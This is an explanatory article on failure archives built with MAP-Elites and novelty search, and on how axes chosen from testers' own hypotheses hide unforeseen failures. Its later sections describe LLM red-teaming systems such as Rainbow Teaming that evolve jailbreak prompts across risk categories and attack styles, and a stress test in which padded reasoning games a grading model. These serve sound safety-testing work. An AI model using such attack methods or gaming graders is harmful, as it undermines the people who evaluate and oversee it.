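# Blind spots in failure archives whose axes come from the tester's own hypotheses

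## How does a failure archive decide which failures to keep?

A failure archive is a collection of test runs that records the different ways an automated search has made an agent fail. The agent may be a walking robot, the software that steers a car, a program that plays a game, or a language model. Engineers build these archives because a search for only the worst failures, or for as many failures as possible, can return a hundred versions of the same accident, and the hundredth teaches a developer very little. An archive sorts the runs along a few axes, such as speed and place of impact, and keeps the worst run for each combination of values.

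Someone has to choose the archive's axes, usually before the first test. If two failures differ only in something the axes leave out, they count as the same kind, and the archive may keep just one. Such a difference is a blind spot.

### Testing an agent by search

Each test starts from a test case, a set of numbers that fixes the starting situation in a simulator. The agent then acts until the run ends, and an oracle, a rule the tester wrote beforehand, marks the run as a pass or a failure. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes such tests in three small benchmark worlds. The agents were programs that had learned by trial and error from rewards.

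| World | What the test case sets | What counts as a failure | The two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander: a spacecraft comes down on a pad | The initial force on the craft | The craft crashes or leaves the screen | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground |
| Bipedal Walker: a two-legged robot crosses rough ground | The sequence of pits, steps and stumps | The robot's body hits the ground | Distance from the goal and angle of the body, both averaged over the run |
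| Taxi: a cab moves on a grid map | The positions of cab and passenger, and the destination | An illegal action or a collision with a wall | Number of actions to pick the passenger up, and then to drop them off |

A pass or fail result is a poor guide for a search because a run that nearly failed gets the same mark as a perfect one. Mazouni and colleagues therefore also gave each run a fitness, the total reward the agent collected, which their search minimised. The rest of this section reverses the sign, so higher fitness means a worse run. Mazouni and colleagues also computed a behaviour descriptor, a function that turns a run into a few numbers or labels. Here it returns the two numbers in the last column of the table.

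The oracle determines whether the agent failed, the fitness measures how badly the run went, and the descriptor records how it failed. The tester can get any one of them right and another wrong. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a paper about robots that learn to handle objects, describes finding a good combination of success condition, fitness and descriptor as the main difficulty in setting up this kind of algorithm, and says that it calls for expert input.

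### MAP-Elites, step by step

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is one of the most widely used algorithms for filling an archive. Mouret and Clune (2015) presented it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* as a tool for design problems, such as finding the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. It is a form of quality-diversity search, which returns many different solutions, each the best of its kind. In failure testing, a solution is a test case, and the best is the one where the agent does worst.

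Before the search starts, the tester writes the fitness function and the descriptor, and cuts each axis into intervals. The intervals divide the archive into cells. Mazouni and colleagues cut both axes into 50, which gives 2,500 cells, and allowed 5,000 tests. The first 1,000 used random test cases. After that, every test went through the same loop:

1. Pick one of the stored runs at random. Each of them is an elite, the highest-scoring run so far in its cell.
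2. Copy its test case and change the copy slightly. For the lander, that means a slightly different push at the start.
3. Run the changed test case in the simulator.
4. Compute the fitness and the descriptor of the new run.
5. Find the cell into which the descriptor falls.
6. If the cell is empty, store the run there. If it already holds one, keep whichever has the higher fitness and discard the other.

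The new run often belongs in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four elites from one of their experiments and found that the lineages often passed through many distant regions of the grid. This is the practical argument for searching all the cells at once, because a mediocre run in one cell can be the starting point for a very good run in another. The archive also supplies the parents of new runs. A run that loses the contest in step 6 leaves no descendants, so the axes influence where the search goes next as well as which runs are stored.

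Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, write the goal as a formula. Let f(x) be the fitness of test case x and b(x) its descriptor. For every possible descriptor value b, find

x\*(b) = arg max f(x), over all x for which b(x) = b.

The goal is to find, for each behaviour b, the test case with the worst outcome among all those that make the agent behave that way. If b(x) is the behaviour that test case x produces, a grid loosens the condition "b(x) = b" to "b(x) falls into the same cell as b". The task then becomes a finite set of small optimisation problems, one per cell. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) sets it out this way.

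The formula doesn't rank any value of b above another, so the search gives a cell full of trivial failures the same priority as a cell full of severe ones. The formula doesn't include the oracle either. Mazouni and colleagues store both passing and failing runs, then use the oracle to identify the failures after the search ends. Since fitness alone determines which run a cell keeps, a passing run with a very low reward could in principle replace a failing one.

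The formula also doesn't set the number of axes. At 50 intervals per axis, two axes make 2,500 cells, three make 125,000 and four make 6.25 million, while Mazouni and colleagues were limited to 5,000 tests. A fine grid becomes infeasible even with a moderate number of axes, so a tester who is unsure which axes matter can't include them all. Some methods divide a space with many dimensions into a fixed number of regions, which solves the storage problem, but each region then covers a wider range of behaviour.

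### Archives without a grid

Some archives have no cells. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) treats grids and unstructured archives as two kinds of container. In an unstructured archive, the algorithm measures the distance between a new run's descriptor and those of the stored runs. It admits the run if the distance to all of them exceeds a threshold that the user sets, or if the run beats its closest neighbour. The threshold serves the same purpose as cell size in a grid. Unstructured archives are useful when nobody knows the limits of the descriptor space beforehand, as *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) also notes. A grid needs a lowest and a highest value on every axis before it can be built.

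Dropping the grid causes a problem that Cully and Demiris call erosion. Suppose a run is alone at the edge of the descriptor space, and a slightly better run is found a little closer to the middle. The new run replaces the old one, and the edge moves inwards. Over many replacements, the archive loses its most unusual runs, which in a failure archive might well be the interesting ones. Cully and Demiris propose a stricter replacement rule to prevent this.

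Novelty search goes further and drops fitness altogether. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, score each run only by how far it lies from what the search has already seen:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x among the current batch and the archive. A run enters the archive when ρ(x) exceeds a minimum value. Lehman and Stanley tried the method on a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 attempts, and novelty search in 39.

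This approach appeals to failure testers because they no longer have to invent a measure of how close a run came to failing. The results so far are mixed. In Mazouni and colleagues' experiments, novelty search found up to 152 per cent more failures than random testing on Lunar Lander but 23 per cent fewer on Taxi, and its performance varied considerably between repetitions. MAP-Elites beat random testing in all three environments, though by at most 12 per cent on Taxi.

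Novelty search also depends on the descriptor, if anything more heavily, because its only signal is dist(x, μ), a distance between descriptors. In the maze, the descriptor was the robot's final position, so two robots that reached the same spot by different routes counted as identical. Lehman and Stanley call this conflation. It did no harm there because the goal was to reach a place, whatever the route. A tester looking for unknown failures can't be sure which differences are safe to ignore.

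### What a reader sees in a finished archive

Two figures usually accompany a finished archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold at least one run. (Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that it is possible to fill, which is fairer to the algorithm but requires someone to know or estimate that number.) The QD-score adds quality to this. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, define it as the sum of the fitness of all elites, with an empty cell counting as zero:

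QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ,

where Qᵢ is the highest fitness found in cell i and t is the number of cells. For the sum to make sense, fitness must not be negative, or filling a new cell could lower the score.

An archive can fill every cell and still fall well short of the maximum total fitness. Pugh and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on a maze, using a grid of 1,024 cells with a top fitness of 1,000 per cell, so a perfect archive would score 1,024,000. Most runs came close to that. Three filled every cell but ended at roughly 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, and many of their cells held robots that had never left the first dead end.

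An invented example on a very small scale shows what a reader gets. Take the lander again, with each axis cut into three, and let fitness run from 0 (a perfect landing) to 100 (the worst crash). After twelve tests the archive might look like this:

| Vertical speed at first contact | Left of the pad | On the pad | Right of the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20, pass | 5, pass | empty |
| Medium | 60, fail | 40, fail | 55, fail |
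| Fast | 90, fail | 85, fail | empty |

Seven of nine cells hold a run, so coverage is 78 per cent, and the QD-score is 355. Five cells hold failures. The grid shows that faster contact leads to worse results, but a reader can't tell from it why two cells are empty. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons for a gap, that no test case leads there or that the search has failed to find one that does.

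Twelve tests produced seven elites, so the archive discarded five runs. Suppose five of the twelve fell into the cell "fast, on the pad". The archive kept only the one with the highest fitness, 85, in which the craft came down upright but fast because the agent fired the main engine too late. In one of the four discarded runs, with a fitness of 80, the craft came down spinning because the agent kept firing a side engine. A developer would repair these two faults in different ways, but neither axis records tilt or spin. Unless the tester logged every run, there is no record of the spinning crash or of how many runs fell into that cell.

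If one axis had measured tilt instead of horizontal position, the spinning crash would have had its own cell, and the upright crashes, on the pad or beside it, would have competed for a single cell. Some variants of MAP-Elites keep two runs per cell, which reduces the competition slightly but adds no information about how the two runs differ.

An archive's summary figures also depend on the cells that the testers drew. Quality-diversity testers now use the same kind of archive for language models. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) runs MAP-Elites for 15,000 iterations on each model and reports three figures, which are coverage, the number of cells with a severity score above 0.5, and the mean severity. The QD-score of a fixed set of runs also changes when someone divides the same axes more finely, which is one reason Kent, Branke and Mouret (2022) proposed measures that don't use an artificial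 grid.

### "Different" has to mean something before the first failure

Before the search begins, the tester writes the descriptor, which is the rule that decides whether a failure is a new kind or more of the same. The failures found later can't change that rule. Lehman and Stanley say the tester's measure has to recognise the types of behaviour that one hopes to distinguish. A designer who wants robots of many heights can meet this requirement easily, but a tester looking for surprising failures has to say in advance in what respects they will differ from everything else.

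An archive can keep a failure the tester didn't foresee, because a descriptor doesn't need to name a failure's cause to separate it from others. If an unforeseen fault also makes the lander touch down unusually fast or in an unusual place, the archive will store it in a separate cell. The blind spot is limited to faults that leave the measured values looking ordinary, and nobody knows beforehand how many of those there are.

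In most work, people still choose the archive's axes. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes the axes of MAP-Elites as descriptors "set by expert users". Some researchers instead have a model learn the descriptor from recorded runs, partly because choosing it well is crucial and hard, as *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019) argues.

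*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) tests models that grade the reasoning of other models step by step, and looks for edits to a piece of reasoning that raise the grade undeservedly. Its archive is a hand-drawn grid of 25 cells, covering five families of edit at five sizes each. The paper notes that two edits in the same cell may differ substantially in meaning and that entirely new families of edit may lie outside the grid, limitations that would remain even if all 25 cells were full.

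## How can an unexpected failure disappear from the archive?

Suppose a team tests a driverless car's software in a simulator, with one pedestrian crossing the road in each test. The team builds a MAP-Elites archive whose axes are the car's speed when the pedestrian steps off the kerb and the angle at which the pedestrian crosses. Each axis has ten intervals, which makes 100 cells, and the fitness is the severity of the collision. The software has two causes of failure. Either the car brakes too late (cause A), or it stops in time but moves off again while the pedestrian is still in front of it (cause B). The team chose the axes with late braking in mind and did not think of cause B.

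A run with cause B can go missing at any of five points.

| Where the run goes missing | What happens | Do the axes cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for a cell | A more severe run with a different cause takes the cell | Yes, they leave out the difference |
| Choice of the next test | The search gets no credit for varying something unmeasured, so it stops exploring it | Yes, for the same reason |
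| End of an axis | A value outside the range goes into the edge cell | Yes, but through the range, not the choice of axis |
| Test generator | No test case can create the condition | No |
| Oracle | The rule doesn't count the event as a failure | No |

### Two causes in one cell

Suppose a search produces 2,000 failing runs, 20 in each cell, 18 with cause A and 2 with cause B. The archive keeps only the most severe run in each cell. Mouret and Clune apply this rule even to the random runs that start the search, so a run with cause B can be discarded at the very start.

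How many B runs survive depends on how severe they are. If both causes draw their severities from one distribution, each of the 20 runs in a cell is equally likely to be the worst. B then holds each cell with probability 2/20 = 0.1, which makes about 10 cells out of 100. The grid records only a speed, an angle and a severity for each cell, so a developer has to replay the runs to notice that the car had stopped first. If A is always more severe, coverage is still 100 per cent but B holds no cells, although it caused 200 of the 2,000 failures.

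Even a modest difference in severity brings the result close to the worse case. Let A's severities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B's between 0 and a lower ceiling s. B holds a cell when the worse of its two runs beats all 18 A runs:

P(B holds the cell) = ∫₀ˢ (2t/s²) × t¹⁸ dt = s¹⁸/10.

Here 2t/s² is the probability density of the worse B run, and t¹⁸ is the chance that every A run falls below it. With s = 1 the formula gives 0.1 again. With s = 0.9 it gives 0.015, or one or two cells in the whole archive, and with s = 0.8 it gives 0.0018, so the archive most likely contains no B run at all. Measuring severity by impact speed would probably produce a gap of this kind, because a car that pulls away from rest will usually be moving slowly when it touches the pedestrian.

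### Why a finer grid doesn't separate the causes

The obvious response is to cut the axes into smaller intervals. The next table shows the expected results if the same 2,000 runs fall at random within their original cells.

| Intervals per axis | Cells | Coverage | Cells B holds, same severities | Cells B holds, A always more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 400 | 99.7% | 40 | 1 |
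| 100 | 10,000 | 18% | 182 | 166 |

Smaller cells contain fewer runs, so fewer B runs share a cell with an A run that can displace them. At 100 intervals per axis, most of the 200 B runs survive even when A is always more severe. But they survive by chance, scattered among more than 1,600 A runs, and their positions don't distinguish them from the A runs. At that resolution, the archive is nearly a list of every failure, which the team built it to avoid.

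The reason is a short piece of logic. A grid adds a second function, c, which turns the descriptor's numbers into a cell, so a run x ends up in cell c(b(x)). Now take two runs with the same descriptor:

if b(x) = b(y), then c(b(x)) = c(b(y)) for every possible c.

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) notes in its description of MAP-Elites that several solutions may have the same descriptor vector, and that a user may also merge several vectors into one cell. A finer grid can separate runs whose different vectors were merged into one cell, but it can't separate runs that share a vector.

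Archives without a grid have the same limit. The distance between b(x) and b(y) is zero, which is below any threshold a user could set, so x and y compete for one place. Novelty search gives them identical scores.

The fine grid in the table could separate individual runs because two real runs seldom have exactly the same speed and angle. The team needs to know whether the descriptor carries any information about the cause. In the example it carries none, since one failing run in ten has cause B at every speed and angle. If B happened mostly at low speeds, its cells would cluster in one part of the grid, and a reader might get curious about them.

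Robot designers face the same problem. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a robot learning to throw a ball in different ways, where the throws are hard to tell apart unless the designer tracks the ball well enough to find where it lands. In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), a simple descriptor did not distinguish similar groups of robots that moved at different speeds, but a richer one did.

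No neutral measure of diversity can settle which descriptor is right. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that anyone who compares two descriptors by the diversity they produce must measure it with one of the two or with some other notion of behaviour. The pedestrian archive is diverse by its own measure, and someone would have to think of asking whether the car stopped first before a measure could include it.

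### Does fixing the elite fix the cell?

Overwriting is harmless if fixing the elite's failure also fixes the failures in the runs it displaced. A developer needs only one example of late braking to find the fault, and reviewing the other 17 in the cell would waste time.

This defence holds only if the elite and the discarded runs share a cause. Suppose every elite has cause A and the team repairs the braking. The repair removes 1,800 failures but leaves 200, two in each of the 100 cells the team now regards as fixed. The team can't use the archive to check whether the runs share a cause, because the cause isn't on an axis and the discarded runs are gone.

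A better version of the defence adds a second search after the repair. With the A runs gone, B runs can fill the cells. The team would find failures in cells it had expected to be clear, replay a few and discover the second fault. This solves the problem of overwriting alone, but it requires another full search for every repair and works poorly if the repair is incomplete. If half of the late-braking failures remain, each cell receives 9 A runs and 2 B runs. A B run then holds a given cell with probability 2/11, or about 18 per cent, if A and B failures have similar severities, and B still holds no cells if A failures are always worse.

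The repair may also change how often B occurs. A car that brakes earlier stops more often and so has more chances to move off at the wrong moment, which may push the number of failures the team left behind above 200. If the team logged all 2,000 runs, it could instead re-sort them by whether the car had stopped before contact, once someone had thought of that axis.

### No credit for exploring what nobody measures

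In the cases described so far, the search produced B runs and the archive lost them. The axes also affect whether the search produces B runs at all.

Suppose that in one test the pedestrian pauses in the road and the stopped car creeps forward, then stops again without touching anyone. This run isn't a failure, but a slightly longer pause would turn it into a B collision. Its speed and angle place it in a cell that already holds a late-braking crash. The crash has the higher fitness, so the algorithm discards the near miss and no later test starts from it. If pause length had been an axis, the near miss might have had its own cell, and the search could have built on it.

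Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) studied this effect under controlled conditions in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*. They define strong behavioural aliasing as two solutions sharing a descriptor although their descendants have different prospects. In one experiment, each solution was a position on a 100-by-100 grid. The search started in one corner, could shift a position by up to three squares in each direction at a time, and had to reach the opposite corner within two million tests.

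When the descriptor was the position itself, novelty search needed 63,440 tests on average to reach the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that mirror-image squares counted as the same behaviour. These squares are equally far from the goal, and the average fell to 27,427 tests. Folding along the other diagonal merges just as many squares, but it gives each square near the goal the same descriptor as a square near the start. With that fold, novelty search reached the goal in only 6 of 70 attempts.

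The two folded descriptors distinguished equally many behaviours, so the amount of merging can't explain the difference. Merging did harm when it joined solutions that led the search to different results. A tester who merges late braking with an untimely restart risks the same harm, because a search that starts from a late-braking run isn't especially likely to reach an untimely restart.

Coarse cells cause a related problem. When Kistemaker and Whiteson gave blocks of neighbouring squares the same descriptor, the search slowed once the blocks were larger than the steps it could take. This happened as the block width rose from 2 to 5 for steps of up to 3 squares, and from 10 to 20 for steps of up to 12. Inside a large block no move looks newer than any other, so novelty search becomes random search until it happens to cross a border.

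These experiments tested novelty search on a toy problem with a known goal, not on finding failures. MAP-Elites is probably less affected, because it also rewards severity and keeps changing every feature of the stored test cases, including those the axes don't measure. It may still find a long pause by chance. Mazouni and colleagues found a similar difference when they changed the descriptors in their benchmarks. MAP-Elites beat random testing with every descriptor, while novelty search found anywhere from 90 per cent more faults than random testing to around 20 per cent fewer.

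Measuring everything doesn't solve the problem either. In another of Kistemaker and Whiteson's experiments, a solution consisted of four positions, only one of which mattered. When the descriptor included two irrelevant positions, 21 of 70 attempts failed to reach the goal, and with three irrelevant positions 29 failed.

Adding an axis also doesn't guarantee that the search will explore it. In the swarm experiments, the richer descriptor included the number of surviving robots, but the search explored that dimension least. Novelty search could collect new behaviours more easily by varying how much the robots moved or how far they stayed from the charging station, whether or not any survived. An axis for the pedestrian's pause would let the archive keep unusual pauses, but the search might still use most of its tests to vary speeds and angles.

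### Values beyond the end of an axis

The tester sets the limits of each axis before seeing the runs, and what happens to a run outside them depends on the code. Marrero (2024), in *GridArchive*, publishes one implementation, modelled on the archive of the same name in the software library pyribs. For an axis with n intervals it computes

index = n × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

adds a tiny correction for rounding errors, drops the decimals, and then clips the result so that it lies between 0 and n − 1.

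Suppose the team's speed axis runs from 0 to 50 km/h in ten intervals. A car travelling at 47 km/h gets index 9, the last one. A car travelling at 80 km/h gets index 16, which the code clips to 9 without warning. If the two runs' crossing angles also match, they fall in the same cell and the archive keeps only one. If it keeps the faster run, it shows a crash at 80 km/h in a cell marked 45 to 50. If the car at 80 km/h swerves and only grazes the pedestrian, the archive may keep the 47 km/h run instead, and the high-speed failure is lost. The cell counts towards coverage in either case.

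Unlike in the contest between A and B, the two runs here have different descriptor values, 47 and 80, and only the grid merges them. A wider range would fix this without a new axis, provided the tester has some idea how wide it needs to be. If the archive stores each run's measured speed, a tester can also spot surviving out-of-range elites afterwards, but not out-of-range runs that lost their cell.

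*Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries* (2019), a paper on card-game decks, bases cell boundaries on the solutions found. Every 100 solutions, the algorithm sorts everything found so far along each axis and redraws the boundaries at equal percentages of the distribution. With ten intervals on a speed axis, the last would contain the fastest tenth of all runs, however fast they were. This removes the fixed upper limit, but it makes cells narrow where runs are common and wide where they are rare. A single crash at 80 km/h would still share a cell with the fastest ordinary ones until the search had found many more like it.

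Janmohamed and Cully (2025), in *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*, drop the grid instead. Using simulated robots that must balance several goals at once, they show that a grid with the wrong limits can miss part of the range of solutions even when the axes are chosen by hand. Their gridless method outperformed the grid-based ones when the space of behaviours had no known bounds. In the pedestrian example, it would give the run at 80 km/h its own place in the archive, but it would not help with cause B, whose speed and angle are ordinary.

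### Failures that no choice of axes would catch

Two of the losses have causes other than missing axes, and changing the axes doesn't prevent either one. A tester who learns about missing axes may still blame them for every loss.

The search can vary only what a test case contains. Suppose cause B appears only when the pedestrian pauses in the road, but the team's test cases set only a starting point, a walking speed and an angle. The simulated pedestrian never pauses, so no run has cause B, and the search can fill all 100 cells with late braking. For the same reason, a search that varies only the lander's initial push will never test an engine that jams halfway down.

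An axis for the length of the pause wouldn't produce the missing runs, because the search can't pick a cell and request a run that lands there. But the axis would make the gap visible, since every run would fall into the "no pause" interval and the other nine would stay empty. A reader of that archive would then have reason to ask whether the simulator can make a pedestrian stop.

The oracle can miss a failure that the search has found. Suppose the team's rule counts a collision only when the car is moving faster than 5 km/h, to filter out harmless contact at the end of a braking manoeuvre. A car that pulls away and knocks someone over at 4 km/h then passes the test. What happens to that run depends on the stage at which the oracle is applied.

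If the oracle misses an unexpected failure, an archive that accepts only failures never stores the run. If the archive also stores passing runs and the tester applies the oracle at the end, as in the benchmarks of Mazouni and colleagues, the run can still win a cell on its fitness, but it is marked as a pass. In their Taxi world, for example, a cab that circles the map and never reaches its passenger passes the test because it neither hits a wall nor takes an illegal action. It would also collect very little reward, so it could hold a cell with a high fitness. Passing elites with unusually high fitness are therefore worth replaying, since they may be failures that the oracle missed.

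If a team has kept recordings of its runs, it can apply a corrected oracle to them without running new tests, whereas extending the generator requires new ones. The team may need to make both changes before the choice of axes matters. Suppose cause B requires a pedestrian who pauses, and ends in contact at 4 km/h. Adding only a pause axis gives nine empty columns, because the generator never makes pedestrians pause. Once it can, the oracle still passes the resulting collisions until its speed limit is lowered. The B runs then count as failures, but without the pause axis they would compete with late-braking failures for places in the archive and probably lose.

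## Where do the axes come from, and why do testers use known hazards?

The team with the pedestrian archive chose its axes because it already suspected late braking. Most testers start from a similar belief. An engineer testing driving software can use an accident typology, which sorts past crashes into kinds such as rear-end and turning collisions. Someone building an industrial robot may have a hazard analysis, in which engineers wrote down what could go wrong, and how badly, before the machine ran. Axes from either source reflect what people have already seen or imagined.

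Testers choose other axes for convenience. Mazouni and colleagues, for example, used the lander's position and vertical speed at touchdown, which the simulator computes anyway. The simulator also tracks the craft's tilt, so this choice still required a judgment about which numbers mattered, even though it looks more neutral than a list of hazards. Testers who copy axes from an earlier paper adopt someone else's choice, which may have been made for a different system.

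Talking with other people can lengthen a list of axes considerably. *RiskLens* (2026) is a tool that finds past AI incidents relevant to a new product so that reviewers can judge whether the same harm might recur. Its designers first described incidents along eight dimensions of their own. After a study with users, they added 13 more, including the vulnerable groups affected, the jurisdiction and the safeguards already in place. They faced the same choice as someone drawing up axes for a failure archive, though RiskLens isn't one.

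### A grid of named harms

Red teamers try to make a language model misbehave so that developers can fix it. Their work is the clearest case of testers turning prior beliefs into axes. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built a MAP-Elites archive of prompts, the texts that a user sends to a model. One axis has ten risk categories, such as "Self-Harm", and the other has ten attack styles, such as "Role Play". The risk categories expand a taxonomy written for Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

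At each step, the search picks a stored prompt and, separately, a target cell, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell's risk category, and then to fit the cell's style. The search discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, it sends the new prompt to the model under test, and a second language model compares the response with the response to the cell's current prompt. The search keeps whichever prompt led to the more unsafe response in that cell.

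In the robot and driving examples, the descriptor was computed from what happened in the run. Here the search fixes the cell before the run. Samvelyan and colleagues did this because a classifier might sort prompts wrongly, and because the rewriting model could neglect entire categories if left to choose them. As a result, nothing that happens in the run can change the cell. If the model under test fails in a way that nobody listed, the search stores the response under the label it had already chosen, or discards it if the current occupant's response looks worse. Most prompts did end up in the right category. When Samvelyan and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the assigned risk category, 95 per cent of the prompts in their archives for one model, Llama 2-chat 7B, still succeeded.

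Overlapping categories cause the opposite problem, where one failure fills many cells. Without the check on wording, the search reused highly effective prompts across the grid with small changes. The share of prompts that GPT-4 judged successful rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the similarity among the archive's prompts also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical texts). Someone who looked only at the grid's colours would have preferred this archive, although it was worse because its prompts were more repetitive.

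The same paper has a second archive, for cybersecurity. One axis lists ten tactics from a catalogue by MITRE, an American research organisation, and the other divides prompt length into ten intervals. *CART* (2026), a later red-teaming system, also uses such catalogues to choose its starting points. Of the 76 cases in one of its test sets, 57 come from MITRE's ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, and 10 from OWASP, a software-security organisation. The other nine are curated risk patterns. The researchers assigned every case to a risk category and to one of nine capabilities.

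Samvelyan and colleagues named the fixed categories as a limitation and left discovering categories automatically to future work. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, lists the same limitation and plan more than a year later.

### What the successors kept and changed

Some successors kept both axes, risk category and attack style. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lets a cell hold several prompts and uses a different fitness function. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lengthens the lists of risk categories and attack styles, and *T-MAP* (2026) adapts the axes to agents that use tools such as e-mail and file systems. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) and *Manifold of Failure* drop the risk axis.

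| Archive | Axes | Cells | Origin of the axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | 10 risk categories, 10 attack styles | 100 | Llama Guard's taxonomy, expanded; a list of styles |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 risk categories, 11 attack styles | 154 | Llama Guard 3; Rainbow Teaming's styles plus one |
| *T-MAP* | 8 risk categories, 8 attack styles | 64 | Two earlier papers |
| Mitra | 6 strategies, 6 text encodings, 6 length intervals | 216 | Patterns reported in earlier work; prompt length |
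| *Manifold of Failure* | Indirectness of the request, authority claimed by the user, 25 intervals each | 625 | The researchers' own scales |

Wang and colleagues return to the usual order and sort each prompt after the run. Llama Guard 3 assigns the risk category, and another language model picks the attack style from the list of eleven. That model is instructed to give exactly one number, with no option for "none of these", so a prompt in a twelfth style gets labeled as whichever listed style it most resembles. The risk axis has a deeper problem, because Llama Guard 3 also scores how unsafe the response is. A harm outside its 14 categories has no row, and a model trained to look for those 14 may well score the response as safe. The missing category and the faulty oracle, which were treated as separate losses in the pedestrian example, would then have the same cause.

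The labels in T-MAP describe what the user asks for, but the harm comes from what the agent then does with its tools. On average, attacks fully succeeded in 57.8 per cent of the 64 cells (about 37), but those cells yielded only about 22 distinct sequences of tool calls. So some cells that the grid counts as different contain the same actions. T-MAP's developers warn that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, and they measured the actions separately.

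Dropping the risk axis replaces one blind spot with another, because the grid no longer separates kinds of harm. In Manifold of Failure, a prompt's severity is the highest of ten scores, one for each category of harm, and the grid records only how the user phrased the request. A prompt that draws out advice on fraud and one that draws out hate speech therefore compete for the same cell if they are equally indirect and claim equal authority. Mitra's archive avoids this problem because he used one generic placeholder request throughout to avoid handling dangerous material, which he lists as a limitation.

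Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, replace the grid with groups of similar prompts that form during the search. They grouped the same 3,139 prompts using two measures of similarity. One produced groups that mostly kept to a single topic. The other, combined with a clustering method that links chains of neighbours, produced a few large groups of mixed topics. They call the choice of measure "part of the definition of a niche, not an implementation detail". Wang and colleagues would object to either measure because prompts with very different wording may use the same strategy and aim at the same harm.

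A failure found during the search cannot add a row or column to any of the five grids in the table. Researchers extended, replaced or removed the category lists between systems, and took most new categories from other lists. Some systems outside this group generate their own categories during the search.

### Why testers look where they expect to find something

Psychologists have studied a related habit since 1960, when Peter Wason asked people to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey. Many guessed "rising by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit the guess. The actual rule was "any rising numbers", so these triples fitted it too and could not expose the error. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test strategy, which means testing cases that one expects to have the property of interest.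 They argue that it is often a good way to check a belief under realistic conditions, but fails in predictable ones, such as when the belief is narrower than the truth.

In an invented example, an agent can meet 10,000 situations and fails in 400. The tester's hazard list covers 500 situations, and the agent fails in 300 of them. A random test from the list finds a failure with probability 300/500 = 0.6, compared with 100/9,500, or about 0.01, for a random test outside it. A tester rewarded for each failure found would therefore test from the list, but a tester who only does that will miss the other 100 failures.

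It needn't cost much to look. With 300 random tests outside the list, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 100/9,500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

Those 300 tests are 6 per cent of the 5,000 that Mazouni and colleagues allowed for each search. But the result depends on the invented rate. If one outside situation in 100,000 leads to failure, the same 300 tests have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding anything, and a thoughtful list is a much better choice.

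Software testers show the habit too. In *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994) ran two experiments in which people checked whether programs did what they should. They found substantial evidence of positive testing, though less among more expert testers. The review *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* reports about four tests designed to show that a program works for every one that challenges it. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, 42 graduate students designed test cases from a written specification, some under time pressure. They wrote significantly more cases that conformed to the specification than cases that departed from it, and time pressure made no detectable difference. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023) pooled a family of such experiments and found that time pressure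 did increase the bias.

These experiments measured how testers chose single test cases, and no one in them had to choose axes. In one respect they hardly apply to red teaming, because the biased testers were trying to show that a program works, while a red team tries to break the model, as the experimenters recommend. But the positive test strategy probably reappears one step earlier, when a team assumes that the listed hazards are the ways the system fails. A team can attack a model very hard in every cell of its grid without testing that assumption. The experiments don't show how often this makes teams overlook a real hazard.

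The 2023 paper recommends that people concentrate on cases that depart from the specification and that automated tests cover those that conform to it. Users of failure archives hope for nearly the reverse, since they want automated search to find failures they did not expect. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* motivates its archive by arguing that a hand-written test suite covers only the failures its designer anticipated, but the archive's five families of edit were also written by hand.

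### What known hazards are good for

They had a reason, which was to keep the archive readable, and the results bear them out. One of the five families pads a wrong solution with extra steps that look like checking. When the grading model averaged its marks over all steps, the search found 44 padded solutions that scored higher than the correct originals. When the lowest mark counted instead, it found one. The named row pointed to the mechanism. If a solution has k steps with average mark r, and someone adds m steps with average mark u, the average changes by

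m/(k + m) × (u − r).

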